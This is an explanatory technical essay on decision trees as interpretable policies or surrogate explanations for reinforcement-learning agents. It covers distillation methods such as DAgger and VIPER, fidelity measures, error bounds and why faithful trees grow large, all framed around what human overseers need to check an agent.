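# Decision trees as explanations of learned agent policies: limits for safety decisions and research directions

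## Learned policies, decision trees and what an overseer needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Its developers set a numerical reward rather than specifying what to do in each situation, and a training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. The policy is now usually a neural network, which a person can inspect only as a very large collection of numbers. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, and a person can follow a small one by hand. Researchers try to write policies as trees, or to fit trees that describe them, so that the people responsible for an agent can check it.

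### The task and the policy

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward for each pair of state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The state is the patient's information, such as diet, exercise and weight, and the action is an amount of insulin. The reward is positive while blood sugar stays in the healthy range and negative otherwise.

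The agent's objective is the return, the total reward it collects over time. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, define the expected return of a policy π in a way that, written out, comes to

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, π(sₜ) is the action the policy picks in that state, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over chance in the agent's starting state and in the outcomes of its actions. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher J. Rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them, so the right action may look pointless at the time. Rudin and colleagues give this as one reason learned behaviour is harder to interpret than an ordinary prediction.

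A neural-network policy computes π(s) with thousands to millions of parameters. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) note in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that these parameters interact in complex, non-linear ways. A developer could publish every parameter without helping a reader understand the policy. A person could work through the arithmetic for one state and find the policy's action, but would learn almost nothing about what it does in the next state. Topin and colleagues conclude that such policies cannot be used in settings with strict regulatory or safety constraints unless a human operator can readily inspect them.

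### A decision tree on a four-cell grid

A decision tree starts at a root node. Each internal node tests the state, most often by comparing one feature with a threshold (an axis-parallel split), and each outcome has its own branch to another node. A node without branches is a leaf, and in a policy tree each leaf holds an action. Each state follows exactly one path from root to leaf. The depth of the tree is the length of its longest path, and its size is the number of its nodes or leaves.

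Kohler and colleagues use a world of four cells. The agent observes its coordinates x and y, and can move left, right, up or down. It receives a reward only for acting in the goal cell at the bottom right, and it stays there once it arrives.

```
 y
 2 +-------------+-------------+
   |  top left   |  top right  |
   | x=0.5 y=1.5 | x=1.5 y=1.5 |
 1 +-------------+-------------+
   | bottom left |    GOAL     |
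   | x=0.5 y=0.5 | x=1.5 y=0.5 |
 0 +-------------+-------------+
   0             1             2   x

              x ≤ 1 ?
             /       \
           yes        no
            |          |
          right       down
```

The tree has a depth of one, with one test and two leaves, and it is optimal. An agent at the top left goes right, then down, and reaches the goal in two moves, the fewest possible. If each action in the goal cell earns 1 and γ is 0.99, its return is 0.99² / (1 − 0.99), or about 98. With a tree that has no test, only the leaf "right", the same agent would get stuck at the top right with a return of zero. Another tree of depth one, "go right if y ≤ 1, otherwise down", is also optimal, but with it the agent goes through the bottom left cell.

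On a larger problem, a tree can reveal properties of a policy that can't be seen from its return. Rudin and colleagues show a tree for Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state has four features: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed of the pole's tip. A plot of the tree's actions against the two pole features shows that the policy treats left and right differently. This need not be a fault, since many reasonable policies are asymmetric, but an engineer would want to know about it.

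### The tree in control and the tree as explanation

A decision tree can relate to an agent in two different ways. It can be a tree policy, which controls the agent directly, so that the agent does whatever the leaf specifies. Or it can be a surrogate tree, which is fitted to imitate the neural network that controls the agent and is used to explain it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts interpretable policies and surrogates in separate categories, and defines a surrogate as an interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a surrogate in a typical way. It distils the agent's policy into a tree by training the tree to copy the agent's actions, then bases explanations on a representation of behaviour taken from the tree.

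A tree distilled from a network can be a policy or a surrogate, depending on how it is used. An engineer may replace the network with the tree, or keep the network running and show the tree to an inspector as an explanation. A mistake in a tree policy leads to a bad action, but the tree still accurately describes what the agent does, and a careful reader can find the bad leaf. A mistake in a surrogate gives the reader a false belief about the agent, which may itself be behaving well or badly.

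Suppose a network has learned to move through the grid by going down from the top left, right from the bottom left, and down in the two right-hand cells. The tree "x ≤ 1" disagrees with it only in the top left cell. The tree would work equally well as a controller, since both routes take two moves, but as an explanation it is wrong in a way that could matter. If something fragile stood in the bottom left cell, an inspector relying on the tree would expect an agent starting at the top left to avoid it, but the network would send the agent through that cell. A tree with the single leaf "down" also disagrees with the network in only one cell, the bottom left, yet an agent following it would never reach the goal from the left-hand side. Both trees have a fidelity of three quarters, where fidelity is the share of situations in which a surrogate's action matches the network's.

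### What the overseer has to do

An overseer is a person or body that must approve, monitor, correct or stop an agent. Topin and colleagues list formally verifying safety, predicting the agent's behaviour and manually inspecting important features as uses of tree policies. Rudin and colleagues add troubleshooting, removing actions that might lead to harm, and understanding the agent's intent. For an overseer, these amount to five tasks, and the grid tree helps with some more than others.

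- Predict the next action. At the top left the agent will go right, and anyone can work that out in a second.
- Find faults. Had someone typed 2 for 1 as the threshold, every cell would pass the test and the agent would go right for ever. A reader can spot the slip without running the agent.
- Prove a safety property, that is, a statement that holds in every state. Neither leaf contains "up" or "left", so the agent never attempts either move.
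- Correct the behaviour. An engineer who prefers the other route can replace the test with "y ≤ 1" and see what else changes: only the action in the goal cell, where every action is equally good.
- Understand the aim. Here the tree gives little help, because it contains no reward. The same tree would be optimal for an agent that earned its reward anywhere in the right-hand column.

When the tree is a surrogate, all of these answers describe the tree. They apply to the agent only where the tree and the agent's network agree.

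### What "readable" means

Calling a tree interpretable can mean several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings, three of which concern how a model works. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once or, more practically, can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but they cannot guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

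Decision trees do not automatically have these properties. Lipton pointed out that the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. A binary tree of depth ten, for example, can have 1,024 leaves. A person can still predict its next action by tracing one decision in ten steps, but cannot hold the whole tree in mind, so the tree is simulatable in one sense and not in the other. Lipton concluded that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Topin and colleagues accordingly describe trees as simulatable if they are sufficiently small, and as decomposable if their inputs are interpretable. Researchers often impose a size limit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the maximum depth of its standard decision trees to keep them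 simulatable.

The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has shifted since 2016. Topin and colleagues use the term for the fact that people can formally verify trees, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to models whose mathematics can be inspected from input to output. Trees meet both of these definitions almost automatically, but they may not meet Lipton's original one, which concerns how a model is trained. A tree distilled from a neural network inherits whatever happened in that network's training.

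Lipton wrote about models that make single predictions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. An agent acts many times in a row, which adds a difficulty that none of the three notions covers. Simulating a tree policy by hand gives a person only one action. To predict where the agent will be in fifty steps, that person also needs the transition rule, which the tree doesn't contain. Everyone knows what "right" does on the grid, but in insulin dosing the hard part is knowing how the patient's body will respond.

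### Replace the opaque model, or explain it?

The best-known argument against surrogates comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It holds that for decisions that weigh heavily on people's lives, above all in medicine and criminal justice, developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin wrote, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Likewise, a tree that matched an agent's network in every state could replace the network, so a tree serves as a surrogate only if it sometimes differs from the network. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which 10% is wrong cannot rely on the rest.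 A surrogate also leaves developers with two models to troubleshoot when something breaks.

Rudin also argues that matching outputs is not enough, because a surrogate can reach the same outputs from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk of re-offending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model could imitate COMPAS well by using race even if COMPAS never did.

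Rudin also argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

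It is uncertain how far this applies to agent policies. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that they knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and well-performing. One of the unsolved problems they listed was determining when a readable policy as good as the network exists. For ordinary prediction, their rule of thumb is that if many different algorithms do about equally well on the data, a simple model of similar accuracy probably exists. They wanted a comparable test for policies. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, raise the same doubt about models of text and images, for which an equally good simple model may be very hard to find or may not exist. They regard surrogates as rationalisations and argue instead that trust can rest on reliability and on an ethical justification for how a system is used, much as doctors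 prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works.

The main reply to Rudin defends explanations that are not strictly true. Sullivan (2024) observes in *SIDEs* that science has never demanded strict fidelity. People learn from scientific models even though these contain idealisations, deliberate distortions such as gas molecules that exert no force on one another. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites supporting experiments. In one, explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists who saw which parts of a chest X-ray had most influenced the model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions, because they followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. The paper also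 acknowledges contrary studies, including one in which explanations increased people's uncritical reliance on the machine.

The reply rebuts the claim that an inexact explanation must be useless, but it is less helpful to an overseer who has to rule out a behavior. Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know where it breaks down, and the radiologists could check the X-ray themselves. A surrogate tree usually comes with an average rate of agreement but no description of the states where it fails. A tree that is wrong one time in ten may be good enough for a rough forecast of the agent's next action, but it can't certify that the agent never enters the bottom left cell unless someone has checked the network's own action in every state that leads there.

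## Copying a network into a tree, and what fidelity measures

To distil a network into a tree, a developer first collects examples, each pairing a state with the action the network picks there. Querying the network takes very little compute, so examples are easy to collect, and the developer's main decision is which states to include. The choice of states also affects measured fidelity, because a tree can agree with the network almost everywhere in one set of states and much less often in another.

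### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The developer runs the network in its environment, records every state it visits and every action it takes, and fits a tree to the records. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, starts with all the records in one group at the root and tries splitting them on every feature and threshold. It keeps the split that makes the actions within each of the two groups most uniform, then splits each group in the same way. When the tree reaches a size limit, or a group contains only one action, CART turns the group into a leaf labelled with its most common action.

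Errors can compound once a tree trained by cloning takes control. A network that balances a pole well keeps it close to vertical, so the records contain few steep angles. When the tree eventually pushes the wrong way, the pole tilts further than it did under the network. The tree has few or no examples from such states, so it is likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

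Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of the states that the network visits. Restated for returns without discounting, the bound is

J(network) − J(tree) ≤ T²ε

The tree can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps of reward, so the expected loss can reach about εT². According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the loss does grow this fast in some tasks. Over 200 steps, 99% agreement gives a bound of 400, which is twice the total reward available and therefore guarantees nothing.

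Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), adds the states that the tree itself gets into:

1. Run the network, record the states and its actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the agent and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the network would have taken there.
4. Add the new examples to all the old ones, fit a new tree, and go back to step 2.

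After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the tree that does best in validation. In the pole example, the second round adds the missing steep angles, each paired with the push the network would have made.

Ross and colleagues prove a different bound when ε is the disagreement rate on the states that the tree visits:

J(network) − J(tree) ≤ uTε

Here u is the most reward that can be lost through a single deviation if the network takes over again immediately afterwards. The proof compares a run in which the tree controls the first t steps and the network controls the rest with a run in which the network takes over one step earlier. The two runs differ by one decision, which departs from the network's with probability ε and then reduces the reward by at most u. Repeating the comparison for all T steps replaces the network with the tree one decision at a time. If the network can recover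 from any slip within about five steps, u is about 5, and 99% agreement over 200 steps gives a bound of 10, compared with 400 for cloning. If one slip can end the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

In practice, DAgger usually earns higher returns than cloning. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and compact networks. DAgger did better than cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots. The copies almost always matched the original networks on the classic control tasks, but they fell short on average on the robots and on Atari games, even with the best method for each.

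### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, although some mistakes cost nothing and others end the episode. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed a version that takes the cost into account. They call the general algorithm Q-DAgger and its adaptation to trees VIPER. It relies on two quantities. V\*(s) is the return the network collects from state s onwards, and Q\*(s,a) is the return if the agent first takes action a and the network then carries on. (The star marks the network that the tree copies, which need not be optimal.) Each state gets the weight

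w(s) = V\*(s) − min over a of Q\*(s,a)

This weight is the amount of reward that the worst available action would lose. It is close to zero when the pole is upright and still, because either push will do, and large when the pole is about to fall, because the wrong push loses all the remaining reward. The formula uses the worst action because nobody knows which mistake the tree will make before it is fitted.

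VIPER follows DAgger, except that before each fit it draws a new sample from the accumulated records, with probabilities proportional to w. Critical states then appear more often in the training data, so CART uses more of its splits on them. On the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, the smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger.

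DAgger's guarantee of finding a good policy requires a convex loss, roughly one that slopes down to a single lowest point. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that trees have no such loss, so both methods are heuristics when applied to trees. Some training algorithms also produce no Q-function. For networks trained that way, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action, which need not reflect how much reward depends on the choice of action.

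They also constructed a task in which counting disagreements picks the wrong copy. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells. With nine cells on each side and a difference of half a point between the prizes, it looks like this:

```
 [-9] [-8] [-7]  ...  [-1] [START] [1]  ...  [8] [9]
        |                                         |
    prize: 30                               prize: 29.5
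```

The network walks eight cells to the left, turns down and collects 30. A tree with the single leaf "left" makes the same moves until the turn-off, walks past it and earns nothing. It agrees with the network in nine of the ten cells it visits. A tree with the single leaf "right" agrees in only one cell of ten but earns 29.5. The first tree ranks higher on agreement, but the second ranks higher if a developer adds up the reward that each tree's own choices lose. The weight w would not separate the two trees, because an invalid move ends the run with nothing, which makes the worst action about equally bad in nearly every cell.

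### Agreement and return come apart

Researchers use at least three measures of how well a copy matches a network, and they suit different purposes.

| Measure | How to compute it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the network's states | Let the network act, and find the share of visited states in which the tree gives the same action | Judging a surrogate, since the network stays in control |
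| Agreement on the tree's states | Let the tree act, and find the share of visited states in which the network would do the same | Finding where a tree policy departs from its teacher |
| Gap in return | Run each separately and subtract the tree's average return from the network's | Deciding whether the tree can replace the network |

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report a case in which higher agreement went with lower return. They trained networks with three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on two Atari games and a simulated lunar lander. They ran each network for 1,000 episodes, recorded the states it visited and its actions, and fitted three kinds of copy by plain cloning: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the features. The lander has eight physical features, such as height, speed and whether a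 leg touches the ground. For the Atari games, the copies use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. The method's name refers to Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the input features. They use these values to show which features matter to the network, but not to choose the states used to train the copies.

On the lander, the tree agreed with the DQN network in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. The logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. An engineer would choose the logistic regression as a replacement controller, but anyone using it to understand how the network flies should be wary, because a copy that collects nearly twice the return is not flying in the same way. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary diagnostic. That is reasonable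 when the copy will replace the network, but fidelity should come first when the copy is meant to explain it.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, found an even wider gap between agreement and performance in the strategy game StarCraft II. On a map where the agent commands eight marines, a VIPER tree agreed with the network 76.5% of the time and won 0.7% of its games. A support vector machine, another simple classifier, agreed 76.9% of the time and won 78.8%. Their agreement rates differ by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to show which copy plays well.

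They blame VIPER's poor agreement on its objective, which they say favours reward over fidelity. This criticism is fair for small trees. VIPER's loss is zero when tree and network agree everywhere, so a tree big enough to copy the network perfectly would not have to give up fidelity for reward. A tree under a size limit has to get some states wrong, and VIPER's weights push the errors towards states with little reward at stake. An engineer would want that in a tree used as the policy, but it makes a surrogate least reliable about behaviour that doesn't affect the reward, which may be what an overseer cares about. The fragile object in the bottom left cell of the grid is an example, since both routes to the goal earned the same return. Liu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward. On a smaller map with three marines, this raised a tree's agreement from VIPER's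 66.0% to 89.3% and its win rate from 77.8% to 87.7%.

Some researchers measure fidelity by comparing predicted values rather than actions. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard fitted trees whose leaves contain linear formulas for the network's Q-values, and defined fidelity as the error in those predictions. For one Cart-Pole network, pruning a tree after fitting reduced its median error from 2.99 to 1.13. But the pole then stayed up for about 15 steps instead of 17, out of a possible 500. An agent acting at random kept it up for 21. Trees copied from a second network, which tolerated more noise, lasted between 54 and 75 steps, although their errors were mostly no smaller than those of the first network's pruned trees. Both networks had perfect scores. Green and Sheppard attribute the difference to the tree leading the agent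 into parts of the state space where the first network had never learned a sound policy. Copying the network's values accurately doesn't help there, because those values are poor.

The choice of test states can by itself create a mismatch between fidelity and performance. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) checked whether the network and its tree copy agreed at each point of an even grid over the state space. They also compared the returns from starting points spread across that space. For Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, deeper trees agreed with the network at more grid points, yet the gap between the tree's and the network's returns grew slightly. For Cart-Pole, neither measure tracked performance reliably. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the grid contains many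 states that a competent controller seldom meets, since every episode starts with the pole almost upright. A grid has the advantage of including rare states, but it gives impossible pole angles as much weight as common ones.

### When 99% is too low

Return to the inspector who uses a surrogate tree to forecast what a network will do. Say the tree agrees with the network in 99% of the states that the network visits, and the errors fall independently. The chance that the tree forecasts every action correctly over 200 steps is

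0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So about 13% of episodes contain no disagreement, and the average episode contains two. To predict 99% of episodes without error, the tree would need to agree with the network on about 99.995% of steps. At the lander tree's 78% agreement, the chance of getting even ten steps in a row right is about 8%.

Real errors are seldom independent. Consecutive states resemble each other, so a tree that is wrong in one is often wrong in the next. This clustering leaves more episodes free of errors than independent errors would, and concentrates the errors in the rest. That may be fine for a rough forecast, but it raises the question of what the episodes with errors have in common.

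The states in which a surrogate tree disagrees with the network may all be dangerous ones. Suppose that a network brakes in emergencies, which make up 0.5% of the states it visits, and that the tree has no "brake" leaf but matches the network in every other state. Out of 10,000 visited states, the tree is wrong in 50 and right in 9,950, so its fidelity is 99.5%. An overseer who reads the tree would conclude that the agent never brakes, and the high fidelity would seem to support that conclusion. A second tree that handles every emergency correctly but confuses two harmless actions in 5% of ordinary states would look worse, with a fidelity of about 95%.

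VIPER's weights would help in this case. If a mistake is 100 times as serious in an emergency as elsewhere, emergencies make up about a third of the weighted sample, so they would almost certainly affect the tree CART builds. The developer still has to report agreement in emergencies separately, because an average over all visited states would hide the improvement, just as it hid the fault.

### States outside the sample, and reasons outside the tree

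Both examples assume that the emergencies occur in the data. The four-cell grid shows what happens when a state doesn't. If every episode starts at the top left and ends after the first action in the goal cell, the network that reaches the goal through the bottom left cell produces the same three records each time: "down" at the top left, "right" at the bottom left, and "down" in the goal. A tree fitted to these records also outputs "down" in the top right cell, which happens to match the network. If the network had instead learned to go up from that cell, and so to stay stuck there, the records and the tree would be the same, and fidelity on the visited states would still be 100%.

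DAgger adds the states that the tree reaches to the sample, but these may also leave out the states that matter. An overseer often worries most about unusual states, and Green and Sheppard's Cart-Pole results suggest that a network's behaviour in rarely visited states can be close to arbitrary.

The same grid shows how unstable a fitted tree can be. Only the bottom left cell has the action "right", so the tree needs two tests to isolate it, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1. CART puts the test that splits off more records at the root. The x test splits off the goal records and the y test splits off the top left records. The full data contain equal numbers of both, so the tests tie. Randomly resampling the data can break the tie in either direction. A sample with 102 goal records and 97 top left records puts the x test at the root, and a sample with the numbers reversed puts the y test there. The two trees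 give the same action in every cell, but a reader would conclude from the first that the agent decides mainly by column and from the second that it decides mainly by row.

Here the difference is cosmetic. In a larger task with a depth limit, a different first test leaves different records for the later tests to separate, so the resulting trees can also give different actions. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, warn that surrogates built with some randomness can give inconsistent pictures of the same policy. Their example is a popular method that fits a linear formula around a single input, where small changes in the data can drastically change the formula. A developer can check for this inconsistency by refitting the tree on several resamples and comparing the actions and the top few tests. Dahlin and colleagues list "consistency" among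 the qualities of a good copy, but they mean stability when someone retrains the network, not when someone refits the tree to the same network.

Even a stable tree with perfect agreement may compute its actions differently from the network. Liu and colleagues concede that matching outputs do not prove that two systems work alike, and that researchers assume they do because they can't see inside the network. The assumption fails most easily when features are correlated. For example, a lander's legs touch the ground only when its height is close to zero, so a tree could test height where the network relies on leg contact. Ordinary landings would not expose this difference, but landing on a boulder or with a broken contact sensor would. If Rudin is right about the COMPAS score, ProPublica's model of it is a real example of a plausible surrogate that misled its readers.

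A surrogate can also suggest faults that the network doesn't have. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which scored perfectly in its test games. They then formally checked the tree and found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which it made the paddle swing back and forth and miss the ball. The original network did not make that mistake. Because they intended the tree to control the paddle, they could repair it by adding a node. But an inspector who used the tree as an explanation of the network would have wrongly reported the fault as the network's.

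### The tree that readers see

In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues print their trees pruned to a depth of three, or at most eight leaves, for legibility. They state that the reported fidelity and return belong to the unpruned trees, so the 78.0% agreement and the 45.6% of return on the lander describe a larger tree than the one readers see. On the records used for fitting, pruning can only lower agreement or leave it unchanged. On new states, agreement could rise or fall, and the effect on return is unknown.

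The printed trees partly remedy this. Each leaf lists how many records reached it and what share of them had the leaf's action. A reader can multiply the two for each leaf, add the results and divide by the total number of records to get the printed tree's agreement on the data used to fit it. In the tree for the PPO network on Ms. Pac-Man, one leaf covers 76,141 records, of which 75,899, or about 99.7%, have action 7. A reader can rely on that leaf for states like those in the data. Reporting the agreement for the whole tree, preferably on fresh episodes, would take one line.

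That leaf also shows how an accurate number can lead to a misleading explanation. Qian and colleagues had a language model describe the path through the tree. It attributed action 7 to the tests along the path and added that "the agent identifies this specific state configuration as a high-certainty scenario". This reads like an account of the agent's reasoning, but every fact behind it comes from the tree. The 99.7% is the share of similar records in which the network took action 7. It doesn't measure how certain the network was in any of them, and the network may not use the thresholds in those tests at all.

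Qian and colleagues describe their surrogates as behaviourally consistent with the original policy because every training label comes from that policy. Even so, the fitted tree disagreed with the DQN lander network in more than a fifth of states. In both Atari games, the A2C network took a single action throughout, so the fitted tree is one leaf, and in Ms. Pac-Man it prescribes action 8 for all 173,506 records. Qian and colleagues rightly say that this case cannot show which kind of copy is best. For an overseer, though, the one-leaf tree may be the most useful in the paper, because it is small, matches the network on every record in the sample, and shows that the agent does the same thing whatever is on the screen.

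### What a stated fidelity can support

The best reply to these criticisms is that the problem lies with incompletely reported fidelity figures. A figure can support definite conclusions if the developer specifies which states it covers and how serious an error in those states would be.

When the tree is only a surrogate, the network stays in control, so the tree's errors don't affect the agent's actions and don't compound as they do in cloning. If the tree disagrees with the network in a share ε of the states visited in episodes of T steps, it predicts Tε actions wrongly per episode on average, and the chance of at least one wrong prediction in an episode is at most Tε. Neither result requires the errors to be independent. This bound supports a modest safety argument. If no leaf of the tree contains a forbidden action, the network can take that action only where it disagrees with the tree,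 so it does so in at most a share Tε of episodes. With 99% agreement over 200 steps, the bound is 200%, which is useless. To lower it to 1% of episodes, the tree could disagree in no more than one state in 20,000. The argument also holds only while the agent starts from the same kinds of states, and meets the same kind of environment, as in the test.

Fidelity can also be measured separately in dangerous states, though this takes more data. If a tree and a network agree in all of about 300 independently drawn emergencies, a developer can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than 1% of emergencies of that kind. If emergencies make up 0.5% of visited states, collecting 300 takes about 60,000 states, and more if many of the emergencies come from the same episodes. In a simulator, the developer can start episodes in emergencies, but only of kinds that someone has thought of.

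For a tree policy, an exact result connects agreement with return. Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap in return equals the sum, over all the steps of an episode, of the average of

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, tree's action)

where the average runs over the states that the tree itself visits. Wherever the two agree, this term is zero. Where they disagree, it is the reward that the disagreement costs (or gains, if the tree happens to choose better). So the dispute between fidelity and return disappears once someone counts disagreements on the tree's own states and prices each one. In practice the prices come from estimates of Q\*, which can be poor in unfamiliar states, and they include only harms that the reward includes.

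Mern and colleagues build a surrogate tree for one starting state, such as the present situation in a computer network under attack. Its branches are possible future courses of action instead of tests on features. An algorithm simulates the policy many times from that state and groups the simulated situations by the action that follows. It adds branches until the tree's actions are close enough to the policy's, within a tolerance that the user sets and can express as predicted loss of value. However, the user also sets a maximum number of branches at each step, and the algorithm stops when it reaches that maximum, even if the tree has not met the tolerance. The agent can also be restricted to the actions on the tree's branches, so that a human who approves the tree knows every course of action that can follow within its depth. This restriction changes the agent's behaviour a little to make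 the explanation true.

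## Why faithful trees grow too large to read

Letting a surrogate tree grow usually makes it agree with its network more often. Without a size limit, CART produces a tree that matches the network on all the data used to fit it. But large trees are hard for people to follow. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) describes a complex decision tree that fully explained an early chess program but that chess experts had difficulty understanding.

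The number of leaves a tree needs to reach a given fidelity depends largely on how well the network's decision boundaries line up with the features the tree tests. This number can be calculated exactly in two small examples.

### A diagonal boundary

An agent moves around a square in which the coordinates x and y run from 0 to 1. It earns more the sooner it leaves by the right or top edge. Its network has learned the best rule, which is to head for the nearer edge by going right if y is below x and up otherwise. The boundary between the two actions is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

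An axis-parallel test draws a vertical or horizontal line, so each leaf covers a rectangle, and the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Suppose a developer cuts the square into n vertical strips of equal width, then cuts each strip horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. The tree's action is "up" above the cut and "right" below it. In each strip the tree is wrong in two small triangles with a combined area of 1/(4n²), which adds up to 1/(4n) over all the strips. The tree has L = 2n leaves, so

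share of the square with the wrong action = 1/(2L)

No axis-parallel tree with L leaves can do better. The leaves cut the diagonal into at most L pieces. A leaf that contains a piece of width ℓ also contains the square that has that piece as its diagonal. Since the leaf has only one action, it is wrong in at least half of that square, an area of ℓ²/2. The widths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when every piece has width 1/L, which gives L × 1/(2L²) = 1/(2L).

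| Agreement over the square | Leaves needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 500 |
| 99.995% | 10,000 |

The last row is the agreement that an inspector needed, in the earlier calculation, to forecast 99% of 200-step episodes without an error.

Extra features make the problem worse. If the boundary is a tilted plane in three features, halving the error takes about four times as many leaves, compared with twice as many for two features. Each further feature that the boundary depends on doubles that factor, so with eight features, halving the error takes about 128 times as many leaves.

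An oblique split avoids the staircase. The single test "x − y > 0" reproduces the network's rule exactly with two leaves, and it is easy to read because x and y are both distances and have equal weights. Most weighted sums are harder to read. In their comparison of about 40,000 distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for Mountain Car, which computes a weighted sum for each action and takes the action with the largest. The sum for pushing left is 0.969 × position − 30.83 × speed + 0.575. Even with only two features, seeing what the policy does takes algebra, because a reader has to subtract this sum from the one for pushing right. Near the valley floor, the car pushes right unless it is already rolling left faster than about 0.01, and its top speed is 0.07. So it mostly pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is a sensible rule.

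### Parity

In the second example, the state consists of d switches, each 0 or 1. The network takes one action if the number of 1s is odd and another if it is even, so flipping any switch changes its action. If a path through the tree skips a switch, its leaf covers equal numbers of odd and even states and gives the wrong action in half of them. An exact tree therefore has to test every switch on every path. It needs 2^d leaves, which is 1,024 for ten switches and more than a million for twenty.

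Allowing the tree to make some errors hardly helps. With twenty switches, a tree of 1,000 leaves is wrong in at least 49.9% of states, barely better than guessing. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness of Deep Forest* (2024) proves more generally that, on parity functions, a tree's error rate stays above a fixed level unless its number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Oblique splits help here too. Tests on the sum of the switches ("are at most three switches on?") give an exact tree with d + 1 leaves for d switches, and a count is easy to understand.

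### What the two examples imply for real policies

Both lower limits on size hold for every axis-parallel tree, however a developer fits it. CART may produce larger trees than these, because greedy algorithms "may perform arbitrarily poorly in some cases", as *SPOT* (2025), a method for optimising tree policies, points out. A search for the best tree under a size cap can remove CART's unnecessary splits but can't go below either limit. The examples also show that a simple rule can need a large tree. A person can state either rule in one sentence, and the trees are large only because each test uses one feature.

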